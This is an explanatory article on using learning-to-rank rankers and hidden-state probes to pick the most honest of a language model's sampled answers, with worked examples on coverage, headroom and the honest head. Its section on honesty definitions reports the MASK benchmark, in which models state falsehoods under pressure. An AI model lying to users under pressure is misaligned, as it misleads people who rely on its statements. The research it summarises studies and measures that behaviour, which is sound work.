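# Learning to rank for choosing the most honest of a language model's sampled answers

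## Honest answers, candidate sets and rankers

A language model can answer the same question in many ways, and another answer may be more honest than its default. It may be correct where the default is wrong, or a plain "I don't know" where the default is a guess. Learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that developed alongside web search, offers a way to find the better answer. The language model writes several answers, called the candidate set. A second and usually much smaller model, called the ranker, scores them, and the highest-scoring answer goes to the user or into a set of training examples. *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct example, a small network called the honest head that ranks a language model's answers by honesty.

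The method can fail because the candidate set contains no answer more honest than the default, or because it contains one that the ranker doesn't choose. Researchers need a definition of an honest answer to measure either failure, and the literature has several.

### What counts as an honest answer

An answer can be correct, match what the model believes, or admit ignorance, and it can do any one of these without the other two. For example, the capital of Myanmar is Naypyidaw, but until the mid-2000s it was Yangon, which is still the larger and better-known city. Suppose a model answers "Yangon" whenever it is asked neutrally for the capital. That answer is wrong, but it matches the model's belief, to the extent that a model believes anything. If the same model once produced "Naypyidaw" by chance, the answer would be correct but would not match the belief. "I am not sure" would name no capital,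 but it would admit a real gap in the model's knowledge.

Correctness is the easiest to check, and most benchmarks check only that. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes how a model that invents a plausible answer whenever it lacks evidence scores the same as one that declines those questions, because a standard benchmark gives no credit for either response.

*Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if its statements match the facts and honest if they match its own beliefs. Lying is a failure of honesty in this sense, and *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for it. Each item combines a prompt that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood with neutral questions about the same fact. If the model answers the neutral questions consistently, the benchmark treats those answers as its belief and counts a contradicting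 statement under pressure as a lie. Another language model extracts the claim from each reply. On 150 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the automatic result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time.

Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (−0.60). A benchmark of correct answers is therefore a poor substitute for a test of lying. These correlations don't show that scale itself causes lying, because developers also fine-tuned the larger models differently from the smaller ones. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their individual scores are out of date.

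Admission of ignorance is harder to place because some definitions of honesty include it in a broader idea. *A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (2024) lists several, from never stating what one does not believe to a broad notion that covers truthfulness, calibration and self-knowledge. The survey itself divides honesty into self-knowledge, which is awareness of what one knows and does not know, and self-expression, which is conveying that knowledge faithfully. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) adopts the same division and treats inconsistency between answers as a fault of expression, not as proof that the knowledge is missing. That reading favours ranking, because if a model has the fact but states it only some of the time, a ranker can try to pick out the answers that state it. Other work asks models for a degree of confidence as well as an admission of ignorance.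 *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trains models to express their confidence using few labelled examples.

*Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang and colleagues, defines an honest model as one that answers what it knows and admits what it does not know. Most work on ranking answers for honesty uses this definition, including that of Xie and colleagues, who also take their evaluation measures from the paper.

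This standard differs from not lying, as the Myanmar question shows. A model that sincerely replies "Yangon" is not lying by Ren and colleagues' standard, but Xie and colleagues give its answer their lowest grade because it is a confident error. They give their top grade to a "Naypyidaw" that comes up by chance, even though it contradicts what the model otherwise says. If a model knows the capital and replies "I am not sure", Ren and colleagues' standard counts the reply as evasive, and Xie and colleagues' counts it as too cautious. A ranker that does well by Yang and colleagues' definition has therefore reduced errors and overconfidence, but its score is very little evidence about whether the model would deceive someone under pressure.

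### How one model produces many answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Suppose a second model has no settled answer about Myanmar, and each word is a single token. The model gives these invented probabilities to the first token of its reply: 0.40 to "Yangon", 0.35 to "Naypyidaw", 0.15 to "I" (the start of "I am not sure"), and 0.10 to "Mandalay".

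Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so this model always replies "Yangon". Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of text generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, that greedy decoding is still widely used despite being a crude approximation. The most probable token at each step may not lead to the most probable answer. Suppose that after "Yangon" the model stops with probability 0.5 and otherwise goes on to something like "(formerly Rangoon)", while after "Naypyidaw" it stops with probability 0.9. The one-word answer "Yangon" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20, and "Naypyidaw" has 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. Greedy decoding misses the more probable answer because it discards "Naypyidaw" at the first step.

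At each step, beam search extends several partial answers with every possible next token, scores the results by their total probability, and keeps the most probable few. With a width of two, it keeps "Yangon" and "Naypyidaw" after the first step and returns both as complete answers, with "Naypyidaw" on top. It drops the abstention, "I am not sure", because "I" came third. A width of three would have kept it. A ranker working on the narrower beam could never choose the abstention.

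Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different answers. A setting called the temperature controls how different they are. The model computes a raw score s for each token, and the sampler makes the token's probability proportional to exp(s/τ), where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding, and a large τ brings all tokens closer to equal probability. In the Myanmar example, a temperature of 0.5 cuts the chance of a reply beginning with "I" from 15% to about 7%, and a temperature of 2 raises it to about 20%. But a temperature of 2 also raises "Mandalay" from 10% to about 16%, so more variety brings in more bad answers along with the good ones.

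Best-of-N selection adds a ranker to any of these methods. The model produces N candidates, the ranker scores each one, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. If four samples are "Yangon", "Naypyidaw", "Yangon" and "I am not sure", and the ranker scores them 0.2, 1.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the user sees "Naypyidaw". Welleck and colleagues point out that the candidates can also come from beam search, which Xie and colleagues use. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to N, because the model has to write every candidate in full.

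The ranker can take as input either the text of the question and answer, as a separate language model would, or hidden states, the vectors that the answering model computes for each token at each layer. The hidden state of an answer's last token is a natural choice, because the model computes it from the question and the whole answer. For the fourth candidate above, that is the vector at "sure". The honest head takes this vector from one chosen layer and turns it into a single number. Researchers had already used small classifiers of this kind, called probes, to look for information inside models. Reading hidden states takes little extra computation, since the model has already computed them, but it requires access to the model's internals, which a developer who rents a model through an online interface usually lacks.

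### From ranking documents to ranking answers

Search engines faced a similar problem decades earlier. A query matches far more documents than anyone will read, so the order of the results matters more than the full list. In 1992, Norbert Fuhr, an information retrieval researcher, set out the general idea of learning that order from data, and the search engine AltaVista launched a learned ranking function in 2003. The training data consist of queries, a set of documents for each query, and a relevance grade for each document, often assigned by human assessors. An algorithm learns a scoring function from these grades, and the engine uses it to score and sort the documents for a new query.

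The training methods fall into three families. A pointwise loss trains the function to predict each document's grade separately. A pairwise loss trains it to put the better of two documents first. A listwise loss compares the function's scores for all of a query's documents with their grades at once. In *Learning to Rank*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007) argued for the listwise approach, saying that training on pairs ignores the fact that ranking is a task about lists.

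Ranking answers by honesty uses the same method as ranking documents by relevance. The query becomes a question, the documents become candidate answers, and the relevance grade becomes an honesty grade. The two-stage design also carries over. A search engine retrieves a few plausible documents with a fast method, then reorders them with a slower, more accurate one. Here, decoding produces the candidate answers and the ranker reorders them.

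A search user can look at the second result if the first disappoints, but a person asking a question normally sees one answer, so only the top place counts. Web documents come from many authors, while all the candidates come from one model and tend to share its mistakes. A ranker trained on pairs or lists learns only how answers to the same question compare. The score of 1.1 for "Naypyidaw" means only that it looks better than the other three candidates, not that it is good enough to show. If all four were confident errors, the ranker would still put one of them first.

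### Coverage, oracle selection and headroom

Coverage is the share of questions whose candidate set contains at least one good answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from precision, how often a system can pick the good answers out of the set. Coverage rises quickly with the number of samples. If each sample has a 35% chance of being the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", four independent samples have a 1 − 0.65⁴, or about 82%, chance of including it. With ten samples, the chance is almost 99%.

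To estimate coverage for a set of size k, Brown and colleagues generate more than k answers per question, count the correct ones, and compute the probability that a random subset of k answers includes at least one correct answer. If three of ten answers are correct, a random pair contains none of them with probability 7/10 × 6/9, so the estimated coverage for k = 2 is about 53%. Coverage for the whole test is the average over questions. This method makes better use of the samples than drawing a single pair and checking it.

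Oracle selection means choosing with the true labels. The oracle takes a good answer whenever the set contains one, so for answers that are simply good or bad, its success rate equals coverage. No ranker can do better on the same candidates, and some do much worse. On a set of maths word problems, Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, from 100 to 10,000 per problem, and coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also tested realistic selection methods, including majority voting, which takes the most common final answer, and reward models, which are rankers trained on choices between answers. These methods often failed to select the correct answers in the set, and the largest improvement from any of them over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

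Coverage includes lucky guesses, so a high figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows the answers. Given unlimited samples, a model that assigns some probability to every possible text will eventually answer every question correctly, and on a yes-or-no question it needs only a handful of tries. Coverage also depends on whether a "good" answer means a correct one or an honest one. For a question beyond the model's knowledge, a set of three wrong guesses and one "I am not sure" contains no correct answer, but it does contain an honest one by Yang and colleagues' definition.

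Headroom is the difference between the result of oracle selection and that of greedy decoding, in other words the most that choosing could add to the default answer. A ranker normally gains only part of it, and a simple ratio expresses how much:

share of headroom captured = (selected − greedy) / (oracle − greedy)

Suppose greedy decoding gives a good answer to 50 questions out of 100, and the candidate sets contain a good answer for 80. The headroom is 30 points. A ranker that picks a good answer for 62 questions gains 12 points, or 40% of the headroom. Now suppose that with a different model, greedy decoding gives a good answer to 70 questions, the candidate sets contain one for 80, and the ranker picks one for 76. The gain is only 6 points, but that is 60% of the headroom, so the second ranker is better relative to its candidates.

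The share can be negative. If the ranker in the first case had scored 44, below greedy decoding, it would have captured −20%, and its users would have been better off with the default answer. The share is also unreliable when headroom is small. With greedy decoding at 50 and the oracle at 52, a single question changes it by 50 percentage points. The share also depends on the size of the candidate set. If extra samples raise the oracle in the first case from 80 to 90 while the ranker stays at 62, the captured share drops from 40% to 30%, although the answers users see are as good as before.

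## A thousand sampled answers per question: how often a better one is there

Choosing among sampled answers can help only if greedy decoding misses better ones. It can miss them for several reasons, which need different remedies.

### Why the default answer may not be the best one

Greedy decoding commits to one token at a time, so it can miss the most probable answer, as it missed "Naypyidaw" in the Myanmar example. A wider search, such as beam search, can correct this kind of mistake using only the model's own probabilities.

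A model may also split its probability among several wordings of one answer. Suppose a model is asked which city the Empire State Building is in and gives probability 0.35 to "Chicago", 0.30 to "New York City" and 0.28 to "NYC", each beginning with a different token. Greedy decoding returns "Chicago", and so would a perfect search for the most probable text, although the model puts 58% of its probability on New York. Majority voting returns New York if it counts the two wordings as one answer, but not if it compares exact text.

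A common association can also outweigh the right answer, and this is harder to fix. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012, even though "Volvo" is in the question. Searching for a more probable answer doesn't help, because the wrong answer is the most probable one. To get this question right, a system has to include "Volvo" among its candidates and then rank them by something other than probability.

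### How many samples a rare answer needs

If a model gives a good answer with total probability p, the chance that N independent samples include at least one good answer is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Each sample misses with probability 1 − p, and coverage fails only if all N miss. For rare answers the numbers look like this:

| Probability of a good answer (p) | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
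|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If each sample has probability p of being a good answer, it takes roughly 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If 1,000 samples contain no good answer, p is probably below 0.3%.

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, which is true of separate runs with the same prompt and settings because no run affects another. It also applies to one question at a time, and using an average p across questions gives a figure that is too high. Suppose p is 20% for half of a test's questions and zero for the other half. The average p is 10%, and for 20 samples the formula gives 88%. The true coverage is about 49%, because more samples don't help with the second half. Real tests also mix easy questions, hard ones and ones the model never answers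 correctly, so their coverage tends to rise more slowly than the formula predicts from an average p.

Brown and colleagues found that, within one family of models, raising coverage from one level to another takes about the same multiple of samples for every model. If a small model needs ten times as many samples to get from 40% to 60%, a larger model in the family also needs about ten times as many, but it reaches 40% with fewer samples.

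### Beams and samples give different candidates

Ten samples from Gemma would include the answer "Volvo" about 11% of the time. Beam search with a beam of ten would probably find it, because it has the second-highest probability of the candidates that Gekhman and colleagues list for the question.

When answers are short, many samples are repeats. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, drew ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. Among the shorter answers, 30–50% duplicated an earlier sample. Beam search never returns the same text twice, although two beams can differ only in wording, as "NYC" and "New York City" do.

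The coverage formula doesn't apply to beams, because they are not independent draws. A second run returns the same ten answers. The honest head ranks beams, so coverage figures from sampling don't carry over to it directly. Fadeeva and colleagues also found that the top ten beams held more than about 84% of the model's total probability on 22.7% of the questions. On the rest, answers outside the beam held at least about 16%. The researchers wanted to estimate a model's uncertainty and did not test selection, so their figures describe only the candidates.

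### The Inside-Out experiment

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether language models encode more facts than they express in their answers. They used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Each model answered about 1,700 test questions drawn from EntityQuestions, a dataset built on the public database Wikidata. The questions are about whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, and who wrote a book.

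The researchers chose these four kinds of question because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They left out capital cities, for example, because there are only about 200, so a model could guess with some success.

For every question, the model wrote one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. The prompt asked for only a name. Llama and Mistral could reply "None", but the prompt urged them to try their best to find the answer. The experiment measured whether answers were correct, so its coverage figures don't count an honest abstention as a success.

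Another language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, followed a short decision tree to judge whether each answer matched the dataset's reference answer. The researchers labelled 1,080 of its cases by hand to check it. The judge found practically all the correct answers. A simple text comparison would have found only 19–40% of them, depending on the kind of question, because it rejects correct names worded differently from the reference.

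The judge also accepted some wrong answers, which made up about one in eleven of the answers it accepted for manufacturers. This could inflate coverage somewhat, since a single false acceptance among 1,000 samples is enough to make a question look covered.

The ranker was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and turns it into a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained it on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly by greedy decoding. For each question, they used the correct greedy answer and one wrong answer, which they got by sampling at a temperature of 2 until the model made a mistake.

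They trained on questions that the model could answer so that a probe couldn't score well just by detecting whether the model could answer a question. That could happen if the correct examples came from questions it could answer and the wrong ones from questions it couldn't. Such a probe would be of little use for choosing between two answers to the same question.

### The K score, worked out on one question

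To measure how well a scoring method ranks the answers to a question, Gekhman and colleagues pair every correct candidate with every incorrect one. The score K is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores strictly higher:

K = (pairs with the correct answer on top) / (correct answers × incorrect answers)

A K of 1 means every correct answer outranks every incorrect one. The full definition also averages over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used one phrasing to save computation.

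The Volvo B58 question has two correct candidates and four incorrect ones, which makes eight pairs. The table shows three of the methods the researchers compared. The first uses the model's probability of generating the answer. The second, which they call P(True), asks the model whether a proposed answer is correct and uses the probability of a "correct" verdict. The third is the probe.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | P(True) | Probe |
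|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

By probability, "Volvo" ranks above every wrong answer except "BMW", which gives three correct pairs. "Volvo Buses" comes last and adds none. By P(True), "Volvo Buses" ranks above three wrong answers and ties with "BMW Group", but a tie doesn't count. "Volvo" ranks above two wrong answers, for a total of five correct pairs. The probe gets all eight pairs right.

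The probe scores all six candidates below 0.5, so it would reject them all, including the two correct ones, if used as a classifier with a cut-off at 0.5. It still works as a ranker here because ranking uses only the order of the scores.

Across the three models and four kinds of question, the probe had a higher average K than any method based on the model's output probabilities. P(True) was always the best of those methods. The probe's relative advantage over P(True) averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

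### How much of the headroom the probe captured

A high K doesn't guarantee a good final choice. Suppose one correct answer outranks 99 of 100 wrong candidates. K is 0.99, but the user sees the one wrong answer that came out ahead. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy when each method selected one answer from the 1,000 samples:

| Accuracy (%) | Llama | Mistral | Gemma | Average |
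|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable answer | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Oracle selection | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |
| Probe, with the reference answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |

On average, oracle selection answers 44.3% of questions correctly, more than twice greedy decoding's 21.2%, which leaves 23.1 points of headroom. The probe reaches 23.7%, a gain of 2.5 points, or about 11% of the headroom. Gekhman and colleagues describe the same gain as a 12% improvement because they measure it relative to greedy decoding's accuracy.

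The probe captured about 15% of the headroom for Llama, 16% for Mistral and 4% for Gemma. Gemma had the most headroom, at 27.1 points, but the probe added only one point to its greedy accuracy. The probe's advantage in K was also largest for Gemma, but this better ordering of pairs did not lead to better first choices.

The simpler methods did worse. Taking the most probable answer captured about 5% of the headroom, and majority voting captured about 3%. Choosing at random from the same samples scored 7.9 points below greedy decoding, so having many candidates hurts performance without a reasonable way to choose among them.

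Taking the most probable answer gained only 1.1 of a possible 23.1 points. The gain would have been much larger if greedy decoding's mistakes came mainly from failing to find the most probable text. So in most cases where the samples included a correct answer that greedy decoding had missed, the correct answer was not the most probable one.

### Correct answers that never appeared

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong, and for 64%, none exactly matched the dataset's reference answer. The difference comes from questions such as the one about the Volvo B58, where Gemma wrote "Volvo" at least once but never the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Only the 56% counts as a failure of coverage, because a correct answer doesn't have to match the reference wording.

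More sampling would probably turn up a better answer for only a few of these questions. On the questions about authors, the last 200 of Mistral's 1,000 samples added only 0.003 to the share of the model's probability covered by its distinct answers, so any answer it had not yet given was very unlikely to appear soon.

Gekhman and colleagues then added the reference answer to the candidate set by hand wherever the model had not sampled it. This raised the probe's average accuracy from 23.7% to 32.0%. In 9% of all questions, the probe scored the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not written a correct answer in 1,000 attempts. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only those questions where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01.

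The researchers conclude that a model can know a fact perfectly and still be practically unable to produce it. Even the best ranker cannot help with such questions, because the right answer is not among the samples it ranks. Answering these questions requires a better way of generating candidates.

The conclusion depends on what the probe detects, and it may have learned partly to favour text that looks like a dataset entry. All the correct answers in its training data matched a reference answer, while the wrong ones came from high-temperature sampling. Such a preference would help any reference answer that someone adds by hand. Even if this had no effect, the 9% is only about a sixth of the questions without a correct sample. On the rest, the probe did not rank the added reference answer first.

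### Lucky guesses in the oracle's score

The oracle found a correct answer for 44.3% of the questions, and the probe chose one for 23.7%. For the remaining 20.6%, the set contained a correct answer but the probe chose an incorrect one. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that some of these correct answers were guesses. For example, if a model has no information about who wrote a novel and samples evenly from 500 plausible authors, 1,000 samples will include the right one about 86% of the time.

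A ranker that uses only the model's own information can't recognise such an answer, because nothing in the model distinguishes it from the other 499. Such a ranker could therefore realistically gain less than 23.1 points. If half the answers the probe passed over were lucky guesses, the possible gain would be about 12.8 points, and the probe would have achieved nearly 20% of it. Nobody knows the real proportion, so 11% is best read as a lower estimate of how well the probe used what the models had encoded.

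Rare correct samples aren't always due to luck, however. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the standard catalogue codes for 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Greedy decoding got only 22 right. The researchers also drew 50 samples per term and noted which terms had at least one correct sample, then trained the model on all 800 codes.

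The model needed an average of 2.9 passes through the training data to learn the codes for which it had sampled a correct answer, and 11.4 to learn the others. By the end of training, it had learned 98.4% of the first group and 69.7% of the second. The difference persisted after the researchers allowed for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

Guessing can't plausibly explain this result. The catalogue has almost 19,000 entries, so even a model that knew every valid code and picked among them at random would have only about a 0.3% chance of finding the right one in 50 tries. A rare correct sample was therefore a sign that the model had stored something about the fact. This inference would be much weaker for a question with only a few dozen plausible answers.

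### A null result on one puzzle

One experiment found no sign that greedy decoding misses better answers. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models a puzzle about when two trains meet. They recorded the log-probability of the model's greedy answer, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. They also wrote a correct solution, presented it to the model as another person's work and asked the model to rewrite or verify it, which gave them a log-probability for that solution. It was not higher than the greedy answer's, so they did not find evidence that decoding had missed an answer to which the model assigned a higher probability.

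For gpt-4o-mini, the only model with published figures, the greedy answer scored −32.84 and the researchers' solution −52.63, so the model gave its own answer a much higher probability.

The test could hardly have come out otherwise, because the greedy answer was already correct, according to the results section, and a better candidate had no error to fix. Ma and Liu call the answer wrong in one passage of the discussion, which contradicts their results. The researchers' solution was also only one of many possible wordings, and the model produced it in response to a different prompt, so the two log-probabilities aren't directly comparable. Ma and Liu warn against reading much into a single easy problem.

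Even a sound version of this test would address only part of the question. It looks for correct answers that are more probable than the greedy one, and *Inside-Out* suggests that these account for little of the headroom. On the Volvo question, Ma and Liu's method would not have flagged a problem with "BMW".

### Larger models and models that reason first

The three models in *Inside-Out* are small by current standards, and they answered directly. Many newer models first write intermediate text, which developers call thinking or reasoning. Studies from 2026 examine parts of the question in such models.

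*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage for Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, with and without reasoning, using up to 100 samples per question. The test used 1,000 questions of the same four kinds as *Inside-Out* and 1,000 from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions. Reasoning increased coverage for every model on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it, as for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. The candidate set therefore includes correct answers that 100 samples without reasoning tend to miss.

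The questions mostly ask for a single fact and require no working out, so the researchers tested why reasoning helped. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2%, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. Real reasoning did better, because the model often listed related facts that led it to the answer. For instance, it correctly named the tenth king of Nepal after listing the earlier ones.

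Those listed facts can also help choose among samples. The researchers had Gemini-2.5-Flash itself check each fact in a separate call with web search, then simulated keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other questions. Because the checks used web search, these gains don't show that the model could have made the same choices unaided.

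Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the original passage up to that point, and as known only if the model usually answered four separate questions about it correctly. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In the models built to think before answering, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

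These failures of recall don't imply failures of coverage. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight answers per question and required more than half of the gradable ones to be correct. A model with three correct answers out of eight gradable ones would fail, but a ranker would still have three good candidates.

Another of their results supports ranking more directly. Most of the models did worse on questions that reversed the order in which the source text presents a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the text's order and 74% when it reversed it. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognise answers that they had trouble producing, at least when there were only three wrong options.

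Reasoning models also don't always give their best answers by default. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that the instruction "think step-by-step" raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall of facts by 1.1 and 1.3 percentage points on two sets of questions. The same instruction did not improve the tested models' performance in mathematics.

These studies show that missed answers are also a problem for larger models. None of them ranked a model's samples with a probe on its hidden states, so they don't show whether a probe would still capture about 11% of the headroom.

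*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) suggests that probes add less as models grow. Its experiments compared a model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" when it was asked whether a proposed answer was valid. The difference between the two scores was good at ranking valid answers above invalid ones, at 0.887 to 0.980 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe improved on this by 0.076 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but by only 0.008 for one with 8 billion.

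*Inside-Out* computed P(True) from the scores of just two possible replies, which makes it essentially the same measure. In that paper, P(True) did worse than the probe for every model and every kind of question. The results may disagree because the 2026 experiments used a controlled set of problems with exact labels, while *Inside-Out* used obscure facts about people and products.

The 2026 paper also attributes most of the models' wrong verdicts to a misplaced cut-off between "yes" and "no", since the models ranked the answers largely correctly. This error matters when judging whether a single answer is correct, but it doesn't affect best-of-N selection, which only needs the best candidate to score highest.

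## Training the honest head on graded answers

The probe in *Inside-Out* learned from individual answers marked correct or wrong. The honest head learns from whole sets of candidate answers, and its labels also cover abstentions, so it can learn to prefer "I am not sure" to a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues trained it for the same three open models, Llama, Mistral and Gemma, on three datasets of factual questions. For each dataset, they kept the reference answers to 2,000 questions as labelled data.

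The researchers first fine-tuned the language model on the labelled questions so that its answers took the form the task required. The fine-tuned model then wrote several answers to each question, and a grading rule graded each answer from 0 to 3. The head learned to give higher scores to answers with higher grades.

The fine-tuning probably also gave the head more abstentions to learn from. A ranker can't learn how to rank abstentions if its candidate sets contain none, and prompting alone produced few. When the prompt allowed "I am not sure", Llama expressed uncertainty on less than 4% of the questions it didn't know in one of the three question sets. However, the model had already trained on the questions used to create the head's training examples. If it remembered some of the answers, its candidates for those questions would be better than its candidates for new ones. The paper doesn't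 measure this effect.

### The honesty value

Grading starts with a check of each answer against the reference answer, either by matching text or by asking another language model. The next step sorts the questions into known and unknown. A question counts as known if

(correct answers) / (all sampled answers) > α

and Xie and colleagues set α to 0.1. Each candidate then gets its honesty value. The rule extends an earlier one from *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023), which has only two values:

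| Candidate | Question | Two-value rule | Honesty value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | known | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answer | unknown | 0 | 3 |
| Abstention | unknown | 1 | 2 |
| Abstention | known | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | either | 0 | 0 |

Under the two-value rule, a correct answer to an unknown question gets a 0 because the model should have abstained. The honesty value gives it a 3, which suits the user but makes it a difficult training example when the answer was a lucky guess. The honesty value also grades a needless abstention one higher than a wrong answer, while Yang and colleagues give both a 0.

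Some answers fit two categories. One prompt in the paper includes sample answers such as "The answer is: Scorpions. But I am not sure." If the reference answer is "Scorpions", this reply is correct but also expresses uncertainty. The definition lists uncertainty first, so the reply presumably counts as an abstention and gets a 2 or a 1. Yang and colleagues explicitly count an answer as correct only if it contains no sign of "I don't know".

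All the abstentions in a candidate set get the same grade, because whether a question is known doesn't depend on any single answer to it. A set can include 2s or 1s, but never both, so correct answers come first, abstentions second and wrong answers last in every set. The distinction between a 2 and a 1 can affect training only if the loss uses the size of the grades as well as their order.

### How many answers decide what a model knows

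Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per question at a temperature of 1 and called a question known if at least 10% were correct, so one correct answer was enough. Xie and colleagues require more than 10%, so with ten answers, two must be correct. This difference affects many borderline questions. If each sample has a 10% chance of being correct, the question passes the first test 65% of the time and the second only 26% of the time. With fewer than ten answers, the two rules give the same result, because one correct answer in nine is already more than 10%.

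Xie and colleagues don't say how many answers they used to train the honest head. They write the number as n, N or K in different places, although their diagram of the method shows four candidates. They also say that the candidates come from beam search when describing the method, but report a temperature of 0.8 "to encourage diversity" when describing the experiments. A temperature setting normally belongs to sampling, so they may have sampled the answers or added randomness to beam search.

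The choice between sampling and beam search affects the grades. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "Naypyidaw", with 90% probability. About nine of ten samples would be correct, so the question would clearly count as known. Beam search would return ten different texts, and if only one of them is correct, the share of correct answers is exactly 10% and the question counts as unknown.

The answers used for the cut-off may also differ from the candidates that the head ranks. The paper's appendix has a separate prompt for testing what a model knows, which asks for an answer without offering the option of being unsure. If the same answers serve both purposes and there are fewer than ten, any set with a correct answer belongs to a known question, so grades 3 and 2 never appear in the same set.

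A cut-off also discards information, since a question with 20% correct answers gets the same label as one with 100%. HonestyBench, the dataset from *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, keeps more of it by storing twenty sampled answers and one greedy answer per question for each of three models. Every answer is marked for correctness, so researchers can use the share of sampled answers that are correct, in steps of five percentage points.

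Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a model directly on their labels and tested higher cut-offs. As the cut-off rose, the model answered "I don't know" more often on questions it would have got wrong, but also on questions it could have answered. The cut-off's effect on the honest head depends on the loss.

### A small network on one hidden state

The head computes a candidate's score s from the hidden state h of the answer's last token:

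s = W₃ · g(W₂ · g(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

The matrices W and the vectors b are the weights that training adjusts, and g is a simple non-linear function applied to each number. The first layer turns the hidden state into a shorter or longer list of numbers, the second does the same to that list, and the third reduces the result to a single score, which can be any positive or negative number.

The linear probe in *Inside-Out* could only add up evidence from different parts of the hidden state. The extra layers let the head combine evidence, for example by raising the score of an abstention only when the question also looks unfamiliar to the model. They add little computation. The paper doesn't give the widths of the layers, but if the first two had 512 and 128 outputs, a head for Llama, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, would have about 2.2 million weights, less than 0.03% of the language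 model's 8 billion.

The head scores each candidate alone, with no information about the others in the set, so comparison enters its training only through the loss.

Xie and colleagues chose the layer that supplies h by trying different layers and keeping the one that gave the best honesty on a held-out 10% of the training data. The last layer was not always the best. If the 10% came from the 2,000 labelled questions, it contained only 200, so chance may have decided between layers with similar results.

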